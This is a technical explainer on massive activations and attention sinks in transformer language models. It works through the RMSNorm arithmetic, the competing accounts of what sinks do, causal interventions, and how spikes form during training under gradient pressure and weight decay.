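Masking the first token's whole hidden state tests how much the model needs it. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 37.89% when the mask was added after training, but reached 62.24%, about 2 points below the unmasked model, when a short period of further training included the mask. The model may have moved its attention to a different token, which could be checked by plotting the attention weights. Shangwen Sun et al. likewise trained models from scratch with much smaller spikes and no loss in perplexity. A collapse after zeroing therefore shows that a finished model relies on what was zeroed, but a model trained differently may not need it.

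## How to follow their effect into attention

An attention block reads only the normalized copy of a hidden state, so tracing a spike's effect on attention starts with RMSNorm.

### What the attention block receives

Take the first token of a text in LLaMA-2-7B, with the average spike values of 2,557 and −1,507, and suppose that the other 4,094 entries have a root-mean-square size of 0.3. For the whole hidden state,

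$$\mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{2557^2+1507^2+4094\times 0.3^2}{4096}}\approx 46.4 .$$

Dividing by the root mean square of 46.4 turns the spikes into 55.1 and −32.5 and shrinks an ordinary entry of 0.2 to about 0.004. On an ordinary token, where the root mean square is 0.3, an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.67.

The two spikes account for more than 99.99% of the spike token's squared length. The information that distinguishes one opening word from another is mostly in the remaining entries, so almost none of it reaches the attention block.

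After RMSNorm, spike tokens with smaller activations have nearly the same values as those with larger ones. Mingjie Sun et al. published the largest activation magnitudes for one text, and the third and fourth were 802 and 477. If these belong to the first period and have the same signs as the first token's spikes, RMSNorm turns them into 55.0 and −32.7, which nearly match the first token's values. Plots of LLaMA-2-7B and Phi-2 show the same convergence for the word "Who" and a line break.

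The exact size of a spike therefore matters little. This table repeats the calculation with both spikes scaled down:

| Spike size | Spikes after RMSNorm | An entry of 0.2 after RMSNorm | Spikes' share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.004 | over 99.99% |
| One tenth | 55.0 and −32.4 | 0.04 | 99.6% |
| One hundredth | 46.3 and −27.3 | 0.36 | 70.5% |
| One thousandth | 8.4 and −5.0 | 0.66 | 2.3% |

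Halving a spike barely changes the input to attention. In this example, the spikes have to shrink about a hundredfold before that input is clearly different.

### How the keys attract attention

An attention head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized vector by a matrix $W_K$. Let $w_i$ be the column of $W_K$ for feature dimension $i$, with the gain included. Almost everything in the spike token's vector is in two dimensions, so its key is approximately

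$$k_s \approx 55.1\,w_{1415} - 32.5\,w_{2533}.$$

A key in LLaMA-2-7B has 128 entries, and ordinary keys can vary in many directions, but the keys of spike tokens must lie in the plane that two columns span. Because the ratio of the spikes is almost fixed, these keys nearly share a single direction in it. Shangwen Sun et al. found that they typically occupy only one or two dimensions. LLaMA then rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, so the keys of a first token and a later period match only before this rotation.

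The key attracts attention if the queries of other tokens point toward it. A query's score for a key is

$$\frac{q^{\top}k}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. It would be natural to expect that a huge hidden state produces a long key and wins by length. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found the opposite in LLaMA-3-8B. The first token's keys were much shorter than the average for other tokens, but their cosine with the queries was large enough to outweigh this. The division in RMSNorm can't explain the short keys, since it gives every token the same length. They must come from small gains or small weights in the spike dimensions, or from columns that partly cancel.

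Not every head works this way. Shangwen Sun et al. compared a head that has a sink with one that doesn't, using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. In the sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lay closer to the spike tokens' keys than to other keys. In the other head, the queries were about equally far from both groups of keys. t-SNE can distort distances, so the cosines Gu and colleagues measured are stronger evidence that direction matters.

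It is less clear why so many different queries point the same way. In GPT-2, an obvious candidate is a learned bias that adds the same vector to every query in a head. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink to this query bias, the way the first feed-forward block transforms the position encoding, and the structure of the key projection. Disrupting any one of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. But LLaMA-2 also has sinks, even though it has no query bias and adds no position encoding to the hidden state, so its queries must get their common direction from somewhere else.

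Softmax turns a moderate lead in score into most of the attention. Suppose a token can see one spike token and $n$ ordinary tokens, all with the same score, and the spike token's score is higher by $\Delta$. Its share of the attention is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-\Delta}} .$$

If the spike token's attention logit is 5 higher than those of 999 ordinary tokens, it gets 13% of the attention. A lead of 7 gives it 52%, and a lead of 10 gives it 96%. With only 63 ordinary tokens, a lead of 5 gives it 70%. Additional tokens therefore dilute the spike token's share, which probably explains why Gu and colleagues measured weaker sinks in longer texts.

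### The change at layer 3

In LLaMA-2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, so layer 3 has the first attention block that receives them as input. Mingjie Sun et al. gave the model the opening of a multiple-choice exam on machine learning and averaged the pre-softmax attention scores over all heads in each layer. Attention did not concentrate on the two tokens with massive activations in the first two layers, but most of it went to them from layer 3 on. Scores between ordinary tokens were often negative, while scores for the keys of these two tokens were slightly positive. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so slightly positive scores were enough to attract most of the attention.

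The pattern was still present in layer 31, where the spike is cancelled. This is expected because the layer's attention block runs before its feed-forward block, which cancels the spike.

LLaMA-2-70B has massive activations from layer 9, and its attention maps for layers 10, 40 and 60 show the same concentration. In the copyright notice dated 2024, the opening word and the token "2" both received substantial attention.

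An average over heads can hide the heads that behave differently. To count them, Gu and colleagues compute how much attention token $k$ receives on average from itself and every later token:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{t=k}^{T}p_k^{t},$$

where $p_k^{t}$ is the weight token $t$ gives to token $k$ in a text of $T$ tokens. A head has a sink on the first token if $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.3, and the sink ratio is the share of such heads. Some researchers divide by $T$ instead. That makes no difference for the first token, but it understates a sink on a late delimiter, because earlier tokens cannot attend to it. The length of the text has to stay fixed in any comparison, and Gu and colleagues suggest 64 tokens.

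| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The last column shows that a spike alone is not enough to make a sink. When LLaMA's input is one token repeated, all the copies have the same hidden state, and Gu and colleagues prove that they all develop massive activations. The spike therefore doesn't distinguish any copy from the others. If each token divided its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to, the first of 64 would receive an average of 7.4%, far below the threshold. GPT2-XL keeps its sinks because its position encoding makes the first copy different from the rest.

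### What spike tokens add to the output

A head's output for token $t$ is a weighted sum of value vectors. Mingjie Sun et al. split this sum into a part from the set $S$ of spike tokens and a part from all other tokens:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\in S}p_i^{t}\,v_i+\sum_{i\notin S}p_i^{t}\,v_i .$$

The value vectors come from the same normalized input as the keys, so all spike tokens in a text have nearly the same value vector, $v_s$. LLaMA does not rotate values, so a token's position doesn't affect this. The first sum is then close to $P_t\,v_s$, where $P_t$ is the total attention that goes to spike tokens. It doesn't matter how that attention is divided among them. The rest of the attention adds up to $1-P_t$, so the output can also be written as

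$$o_t\approx P_t\,v_s+(1-P_t)\,\bar v_t ,$$

where $\bar v_t$ is the average of the ordinary tokens' values, weighted by their attention.

The term $P_t\,v_s$ acts as an added constant if $P_t$ is steady. If $P_t$ drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the term becomes about a tenth shorter but keeps its direction. In the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the spike tokens are "Summer" and the first period. Mingjie Sun et al. plotted the first sum for every token in this prompt and found it nearly identical across tokens. They also found that, within each of layers 3, 15 and 30, the sums were very similar across four more prompts. These comparisons are visual, use short prompts and don't measure how much $P_t$ varies, so they are better evidence that the term's direction is constant than that its size is.

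One hidden state supplies many different constants in this way. Each head has its own value matrix, and in LLaMA-2-7B the spikes are present at the input of 29 attention blocks with 32 heads each, so the same two entries produce 928 vectors of 128 numbers. For this reason, Shangwen Sun et al. describe massive activations as implicit parameters.

### What the constant may be for

Mingjie Sun et al. argue that the model needs the constant as a bias, partly because LLaMA-2 works normally when the spikes are fixed at their average values but collapses when they are removed. They also found that a small GPT-2 trained with explicit bias vectors in attention doesn't develop massive activations. Their account also explains why the spikes appear on the first token and on periods. The first token is the only one that every position can attend to, and a period has little meaning to lose if the model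 overwrites it. The spikes appear only after a few layers, which would leave time for attention to copy the token's meaning elsewhere.

GPT-OSS provides some indirect support. Each of its heads has a learned number that takes part in softmax and absorbs attention without adding anything to the output. The models still have massive activations and sinks on the first token, which suggests they need more than somewhere to put unused attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al.) proposes that they still need the first token because the learned number has no value vector and can't supply a bias, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

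A different account starts from the length of $v_s$. In LLaMA-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. A head that gives such a token most of its attention has an output close to zero, and softmax leaves it no other simple way to produce one. They conclude that the sink stores surplus attention without contributing to the value computation.

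*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma-7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

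*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports similar switching in other heads, in Llama and OLMo, which have sinks on some kinds of text but not on others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts with strong and weak sinks from a collection of 20,000 and found that the difference arose mainly in the middle and late layers. So $P_t$ depends on the text in at least some heads, which fits a switch better than a fixed bias.

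A short value vector can still produce a bias. Suppose $v_s$ is a tenth as long as an ordinary value vector and $P_t$ is 0.95. The constant term is then 0.095 times as long as an ordinary value vector, while the other term is at most 0.05 times as long, so the head adds little in total but most of what it adds is constant.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sinks systematically point against those of tokens that carry meaning. After an experiment that set the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-8B, it concludes that sinks suppress the effect of weak attention rather than contributing nothing.

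The formula for $o_t$ shows how this could work. Suppose $v_s$ points exactly opposite to $\bar v_t$ and is a tenth as long. If ordinary tokens receive 10% of the attention, they contribute 0.1 and the constant cancels 0.09 of it, leaving 0.01. If they receive 50%, 0.45 remains. Five times as much attention produces 45 times as much output, so the constant acts as a soft threshold. These numbers are invented, and real value vectors won't oppose each other exactly. But if the constant works this way, it helps the head produce almost no output, and the first two accounts no longer conflict.

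Barbero and colleagues look at the whole network instead of one head. Every attention step averages information from several tokens, and after many layers this averaging can make the tokens' representations too similar to tell apart. They argue that sinks slow it down. Their measure is how much the final state of token $j$ changes when the initial state of token $i$ changes slightly:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)} .$$

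$C$ limits how much any layer can increase a difference. A path specifies which token the information has reached after each of the $L$ layers. The factor $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight for the path's step at layer $\ell$, summed over the heads, plus a fixed amount if the information stays at the same token.

A sink at the first token shrinks the product because it takes attention from the steps between other tokens. Under the causal mask, the first token receives nothing from later tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) also emphasizes, so no path from a later token can run through it. If heads give the first token 90% of their attention, each step between two ordinary tokens has a tenth of the weight it could have had, and a path with three such steps has a thousandth.

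This is only an upper bound, and the derivation ignores normalization and how a changed token alters the attention weights. Barbero and colleagues therefore replaced one word in a text, such as "greatest" with "best", and followed the change through the layers of Gemma-7B. The other tokens' representations changed little when the BOS token was present. When it was removed, attention became much smoother and the change spread widely.

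The choice of model weakens this evidence. Gemma-7B barely works without its BOS token, so the experiment compares a working model with a broken one. A small edit might spread further in a broken model for many reasons. LLaMA-2-7B would be a poor substitute because its first word becomes the sink when BOS is removed. A better test would lower $P_t$ directly in a few heads while the model still predicts text well.

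The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, which have more layers in which tokens can mix. Barbero and colleagues confirmed this in the Llama 3.1 family, where about 80% of the heads in the 405-billion-parameter model form strong sinks. However, Gu and colleagues examined five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. LLaMA-2-13B even has a slightly lower sink ratio (91.7%) than LLaMA-2-7B (92.5%). The prediction therefore doesn't hold in general, though differences in training may hide the effect of size.

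A head that does nothing on a given token also passes on no information, so the second and third accounts largely describe the same behavior at different scales. The bias account is a separate claim, that the model depends on the particular vector $v_s$. Setting $v_s$ to zero while leaving the attention weights unchanged can test this claim. Averaging the spikes can't, because it preserves both the keys and the values.

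### Whether the spike causes the sink

Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations cause attention sinks. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activation arises in layer 7, and a clear sink appears in layer 8. The activation gives the first token's hidden state the same direction in every text, so its key becomes a fixed reference point and its attention scores hardly depend on the input. They therefore reject the view that softmax is the main cause of sinks. Their method WeMask, which hides some of the first token's dimensions from attention, greatly weakened the sink without removing it. Removing the sink completely made the model worse.

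The timing is good evidence that the spike strengthens the sink, but not that the spike starts it. Shi and colleagues note that in layer 7, some attention already concentrates on the first token. The spike can't have caused this, because that layer's attention block runs before the feed-forward block that writes the spike. They attribute this early attention to a rigid direction that the hidden state has already acquired. If they are right, a direction can attract attention before any massive activation exists.

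The masking result is also ambiguous because WeMask probably leaves the spikes in place. Even if the spike fixes the direction of the key, softmax still turns the resulting higher attention score into a sink.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the source of the spike, which is what a feed-forward block adds to the BOS token. Doing this in the first layer of LLaMA-3-8B lowered the sink ratio from 85–100% to zero at every depth. The BOS token's norm is normally about a hundred times that of other tokens, but with the contribution removed it stayed within twice theirs.

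Models that build the spike in stages required removing the contributions of several layers, two in Qwen2-7B and four in Pythia-410M. The reported results for these models were similar, with some exceptions in which sinks persisted. In a comparison of six models, the change in the BOS token's norm at one layer correlated moderately (0.58) with the change in the sink ratio at the next.

Clipping the spike in Pythia-410M changes only the largest value, so it is a more selective test than removing a whole block's output. Sinks generally weakened as the clipping limit was lowered, but the trend was uneven. RMSNorm would produce some of this unevenness, because attention hardly changes as the spike shrinks until the spike no longer dominates the hidden state. The LLaMA-3-8B test removed a whole block's output, so it shows only that the model's sinks depend on that block, most likely because of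 the spike.

The same experiments link massive activations to what Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call compression. Stack the hidden states of a text as the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their entropy is

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

If $c$ is the spike token's squared length divided by the summed squared lengths of all the other tokens, then the largest share is at least

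$$p_1\ge\frac{c}{c+1}.$$

For the LLaMA-2-7B example with 1,000 ordinary tokens, $c$ is about 24, so one direction accounts for at least 96% of the total. The entropy is at most about 0.64 bits, out of a possible 10 or so. In the six models, the BOS token's norm and the entropy had a correlation of −0.9 across layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models process text in three phases. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it while attention sinks limit further mixing, and late layers refine it for prediction. In their tests, simple classifiers applied to the hidden states worked best at 25% to 75% of the model's depth, while next-token prediction kept improving through the final layer.

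The bound holds even if the 1,000 ordinary tokens are as varied as they can be, so it is not evidence that the model has simplified its representation of those tokens, or that such simplification is why classifiers work well in the middle layers. Recomputing the entropy without the spike token's row would show how much compression remains.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) reports that attention sinks came back when massive activations were suppressed entirely and the sink token's value vector was also removed. A token can therefore attract attention without a massive activation, even though removing the activation often destroys the sink.

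The paper's explanation is that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the others. In the formula for $o_t$, a large $P_t$ reduces what ordinary tokens receive from each other, but it also sends $P_t\,v_s$ to all of them. A spike keeps $v_s$ short and nearly constant, whereas without one $v_s$ would carry the first token's content at full strength into every later token. This could distort the queries and keys of deeper layers enough to break the sink there. Deleting $v_s$ would prevent the distortion.

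On this reading, the LLaMA-3-8B and ICML results are compatible. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the spike but left the value vector in place, so the sink could have disappeared because of what the first token was now adding to the other tokens.

The spike and the sink may also share an earlier cause. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) examines Llama-3.2-3B with texts that repeat one token and contain no BOS token. Every copy in such a text has the same attention output as a lone token, and Yona and colleagues found that repeated tokens spike under this condition. Inserting a different token ends this state. Both massive activations and sinks appeared where the state persisted, although their responses depended on the tokens used, for reasons the paper does not explain. The shared state explains where both occur, but the spike could still be a necessary step between that state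 and the sink.

Shangwen Sun et al. trained models that have strong attention sinks but much smaller spikes. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, suggest that the connection between sinks and spikes arises through gradients. Neither finding settles how an existing model such as LLaMA-3-8B uses its spikes.

A more precise intervention could separate the spikes' effect on keys from their effect on values. The key and value projections read the same normalized vector, but a researcher can give each its own copy. One run would remove the spikes only from the copy that produces the first token's keys, and another would remove them only from the copy that produces its values. If Shi and colleagues are right that the spike creates the sink by fixing the key, the first run should destroy the sink and the second should largely preserve it. If the spike mainly keeps the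 value vector harmless, the results should be reversed.

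## How they form during training

An untrained model has no massive activations. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, found none at step 0 in the Pythia models. By the last step (143,000), the largest activation was 83 times the median in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 times in the 12-billion-parameter model.

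Spikes and sinks arise at about the same time. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that in Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, the first token's norm and the sink ratio both rose around step 1,000 and moved together until the end of training. Gu and colleagues saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in small models they trained themselves. We can't tell from this timing which of the two comes first, because the public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after step 512. Anyone training a new model can record both measures much more often.

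### What to log

McClendon and colleagues took measurements every 50 steps, always on the same 24 validation texts of 512 tokens. A log of this kind should contain, for the spike token at each layer:

- the largest entries in order of size, with their dimensions and signs
- the median magnitude
- the root mean square (RMS) of the hidden state
- the norms of the weights that write to the leading dimensions, which are rows of $W_{\text{down}}$ and of the attention output projection

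The log should also include the position of the spike token. Saving the optimizer's state with each checkpoint (every 500 steps in their runs) lets researchers resume training from any checkpoint with one setting changed.

The maximum and the median need separate entries because their ratio can rise while the massive activation shrinks. The RMS also needs its own entry because a few large values don't dominate it in every model. Removing the largest value in McClendon and colleagues' 51-million-parameter model changed the RMS by only about 5%.

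The ranked entries show that the massive activation in this small model is an extreme case of a general pattern in which values rise and then decline during training. Of the dimensions with sizeable values, all 98 in layer 2 and 382 of 398 in layer 5 followed this pattern. Dimensions with larger values tended to peak later, although the run stopped at step 40,000 and would have missed any peaks after that.

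### The growth curve

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues plotted the ratio of maximum to median against training time for all 188 layers of nine Pythia models, averaging over 10 text samples at each checkpoint. They fitted one formula to every layer:

$$r(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x_t}\ln x_t + K,\qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0 .$$

Here $t$ is the training step, $A$ sets the height of the curve, $\kappa$ sets how quickly it decays, $\gamma$ sets the time scale, $t_0$ shifts the curve in time, and $K$ is the level the ratio eventually approaches. Each layer has its own values for the five parameters.

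The logarithm makes the ratio climb quickly at first and then more slowly, while the exponential eventually pulls it back down. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\kappa x_t \ln x_t = 1$, so the peak is at

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{e^{W(1/\kappa)} - t_0}{\gamma},$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $u \mapsto u e^u$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the curve turns when $x_t$ reaches about 5.7. If $t_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/10{,}000$, that happens near step 47,000.

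The fits reproduce two kinds of curve. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio usually peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then falls. In the middle layers, where the massive activations are largest, the ratio is still rising when training ends. The average $R^2$, the share of variation the curve explains, is 0.984 over all layers, ranging from 0.931 in the smallest model to 0.996 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

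The close fit is only limited evidence for the formula, because five free parameters are enough to follow most smooth curves with one bend, and the fit is judged on the same points used to produce it. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues derived the formula from the shape of the data and leave its theoretical basis as an open question. The formula also implies that activations in the middle layers will eventually peak, since $\kappa$ is positive in every fit, but no Pythia run is long enough to check this.

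They also tried to predict the five parameters from a model's architecture. On held-out layers, the best $R^2$ was 0.85 for $K$ and 0.66 for $\kappa$, but only 0.06 for $\gamma$, which most strongly influences when the peak comes. Architecture therefore partly predicts how high the ratio ends up, but predicts very little about timing. Even the result for $K$ may be optimistic, because the 188 layers come from only nine models and are far from independent.

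The main predictor of a high $K$ was a small number of attention heads relative to the hidden dimension. Shangwen Sun et al. ran a similar test on 7-billion-parameter models by splitting the same total attention width into different numbers of heads. The largest activation was 1,205 with 512 heads, 3,818 with 32 and 3,429 with 16. This matches the trend in Pythia except for the drop from 32 heads to 16.

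### Which dimensions become spike dimensions

The spike dimensions depend on the random seed. McClendon and colleagues compared runs that shared their architecture and data:

| Model | Seed | Three leading dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 51M-parameter model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M-parameter model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410M | default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
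| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three Pythia runs have no leading dimension in common. Random choice would almost always give the same result, since two random sets of three out of 1,024 dimensions overlap less than 1% of the time. The two small models share dimension 399, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The layer where the spike first appears and the number of spike dimensions also changed with the seed. A list of a model's spike dimensions therefore doesn't carry over when the model is retrained.

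The dimensions with the largest activations settle early in a training run. The top three at the end of Pythia-410M's training were already the top three around step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation moved from dimension 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. Lower ranks take longer to settle, and the activation in the dimension that once ranked fourth in Pythia-410M later collapsed.

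In Pythia-410M, the ratio of the maximum activation to the median had largely settled by step 10,000, but the gap between the leading dimensions and the rest kept widening until the end of training. A model can therefore have very large activations long before they are clearly separated from the rest.

### The gradient account

Once a spike is large, its exact size barely changes the output of RMSNorm, so the forward pass does little to explain why a spike would grow from 300 to 3,000. Chen and Yao look for an explanation in the backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and activation.

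A head's output $o_t$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the gradient for the value vector of token $s$ collects a contribution from every token that attends to it:

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} p_s^t\,\nabla_{o_t}\mathcal{L} .$$

Attention carries values forward and gradients back along the same connections, using the same attention weights. If most later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients converge on it, an effect Chen and Yao call a gradient sink.

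Its size depends on how far the incoming signals agree. Let $M$ be the sum of the attention weights $p_s^t$ and $S$ the sum of their squares. If the incoming gradients have a common part $\mu$ plus noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$, with covariance between tokens at most $\rho$, then

$$M^2\|\mu\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}\|^2 \le M^2\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2 S + \rho\,(M^2 - S).$$

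Suppose 1,000 tokens each give the sink half of their attention, so that the weights sum to $M = 500$ and their squares sum to $S = 250$. The sink receives 500 times the gradient of one token if the tokens' gradients are identical, and about $\sqrt{250} \approx 16$ times if they are unrelated.

Chen and Yao compared the gradient at the first token with the average gradient over the next 31 tokens, measured at the normalized input to attention. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, in models of 0.1 to 1 billion parameters that they trained and in released models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the excess came through the values and some through the keys. The first token's query gradient is exactly zero, because the token can attend only to itself, whatever its query is.

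The gradients for the released models were measured on a new batch of text after training, so they are not the gradients that shaped those models. The measurements on the models trained for the study are more relevant because they cover checkpoints throughout training, and they show the same pattern.

### How a large hidden state reduces the gradient

Since RMSNorm removes overall size, a small change of fixed size has half as much effect on the output if the hidden state is twice as long, and the gradient that returns through RMSNorm is half as large. In general,

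$$\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\| \le \frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\|\nabla_{\bar x}\mathcal{L}\| ,$$

where $g_i$ are the learned gains, $\bar x$ is the output of RMSNorm and $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ is the part of the gradient that passes through it.

In the LLaMA-2-7B example, the first token has an RMS of about 46, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary token. With the same gains, the limit on the returned gradient is about 150 times lower for the first token, which would be enough to offset a gradient 10 to 100 times larger than that of other tokens. The comparison is rough because Chen and Yao did not measure LLaMA-2-7B.

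In the measured models, attention amplified the gradient most at the first token, and RMSNorm also reduced it most there. The total gradient in the residual stream changed little across the attention block.

The bound shows that a large hidden state would shrink the gradient, but not how training produces one, since the loss doesn't reward small gradients. Geometry may be part of the answer. Rescaling $x$ doesn't change the output of RMSNorm, so the gradient that returns through it is perpendicular to $x$, and a step in a perpendicular direction always makes $x$ longer. The hidden state with the largest gradient would then grow fastest, until its length shrank the gradient. This is only a conjecture, and the weights that change the first token's hidden state also process every other token.

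The bound depends on the RMS of the whole token, so it shouldn't matter which dimensions supply it. McClendon and colleagues tested this in the 51-million-parameter model by removing the largest dimensions one at a time and multiplying the remaining gradient by the RMS. If the gradient varies as 1/RMS, this product should stay constant. The product was 0.94 without the massive activation and between 0.89 and 0.95 without the other large dimensions. But removing the massive activation changes the RMS by only 5%, which is no more than the spread of these results, so they would have looked much the same even if the gradient didn't depend on the RMS.

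In a more convincing experiment, they doubled the weights that write the massive activation and resumed training. In a second copy of the model, they scaled up the 16 largest dimensions together until the RMS had risen by the same amount. The first edit distorted the hidden state's direction 11 times as much, yet within 300 steps training had removed similar shares of the excess, 73% and 71%. Training in this model evidently corrects the token's total size rather than the massive activation in particular.

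### Testing the account with V-scale

If massive activations grow in response to gradient pressure, weakening the gradient by other means should make them smaller, even if the attention sink remains. Chen and Yao built V-scale to test this. It multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\,v ,$$

where $C$ starts near the typical squared length of a value vector in an untrained model. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If $\|v\|^2 = C/9$, the factor is 0.1, and the returning gradient shrinks to 0.1 of its size in most directions and to 0.28 along $v$ itself. If $\|v\|^2 = 9C$, the gradient is nearly unchanged. Queries and keys are not rescaled.

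Chen and Yao trained two pairs of models, each pair on the same data with and without V-scale. The smaller models had 0.3 billion parameters and were trained on 21 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 26 billion. In the smaller pair, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio of the first token from 40.3 to 5.6. At both sizes, the first token's hidden state became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained strong and grew slightly stronger in several layers. The largest reduction was in the output of the feed-forward blocks, which V-scale doesn't modify directly.

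V-scale also shrinks the values in the forward pass, which could be the real reason the first token's hidden state gets smaller. Chen and Yao therefore changed only the gradients in a third 0.3-billion-parameter model. The hidden state shrank by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained. This control is the best evidence for the gradient account, although they did not repeat it at 1 billion parameters.

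One ambiguity remains because the weaker gradient reaches both the first token's hidden state, as intended, and the value matrix, which then learns differently. Weakening only the gradient that continues to the hidden state would separate the two effects.

Losing the massive activations did not make the 1-billion-parameter model worse overall. Perplexity on WikiText was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it. Accuracy rose on some tasks and fell slightly on others. Accuracy at finding one of several similar items in a 2,048-token text rose from 65.0% to 71.6%, but results on a harder single-item test were mixed. Using a fixed 8-bit activation range reduced the ordinary model's retrieval accuracy almost to zero, while the V-scale model tolerated it.

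Kim, Shin and Park (2026) provide independent but less specific evidence in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. They trained two models with the Pythia-410M architecture, one with a gate on the attention output. Without the gate, attention to the first token, its value gradient and the size of its hidden state all rose in the same middle and late layers. The gate lowered the gradient ratio from 25.4 to 5.7 and the largest activation from 320 to 67. It also cut average attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%, so this comparison can't show whether the largest activation shrank because the gradient fell or because the sink had nearly disappeared.

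One result from Shangwen Sun et al. seems to contradict this account. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, which should have reduced the pressure toward large activations, but the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. However, they measured sinks over 64 positions, while the loss came only from much later ones. Tokens at those later positions may still have attended heavily to the first token. Measuring their attention would show whether the result contradicts the account.

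### Weight decay

Chen and Yao's bound is the minimum size a hidden state must have to keep the gradient below a given level, but it sets no maximum. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay limits how large the state grows.

Researchers took a checkpoint of the 51-million-parameter model from near the peak of its massive activation and continued training for 8,000 steps with the same data in the same order. Without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined on schedule. This is causal evidence that weight decay reduces the general scale of activations. The massive activation itself was noisier and, at a constant learning rate, leveled off instead of falling.

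They then varied the decay coefficient $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower, with a peak size of roughly

$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/2} .$$

Four times as much decay halves the peak. With no decay at all, they saw no peak before the run ended.

Their explanation is a balance between growth and decay. AdamW, the optimizer most language models use, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Let $w$ be the weights that write the massive activation and $u$ the gradient after this division. Each step changes the weights by $-\eta(u + \lambda w)$, with learning rate $\eta$, so they grow as long as

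$$\tilde G = \frac{-\langle w, u\rangle}{\|w\|^2} > \lambda ,$$

and peak when the two sides are equal. Suppose the outward push, $\tilde G\,\|w\|$, weakens as $1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the activation and is proportional to $\|w\|$. At the peak, $1/m \propto \lambda m$, which gives the exponent of −1/2.

McClendon and colleagues chose the $1/m$ law because it reproduces the measured exponent, so matching that exponent doesn't confirm the law. The law also implies that $\|w\|$ grows as the square root of time before the peak, which they observed. But random updates would also produce both results. If each step moves $w$ by a length $\eta a$ at a right angle to $w$, $\|w\|$ grows as the square root of time until weight decay stops the growth at $a\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$. Their derivation drops the term that causes this growth.

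Measurements in Pythia-410M are better evidence that the push is real. $\tilde G$ was above that model's decay coefficient of 0.01 for the large dimensions and near zero for randomly chosen ones. Without AdamW's division, the push on the large dimensions was only about 0.0001, too weak to offset the decay, so the optimizer is part of the mechanism.

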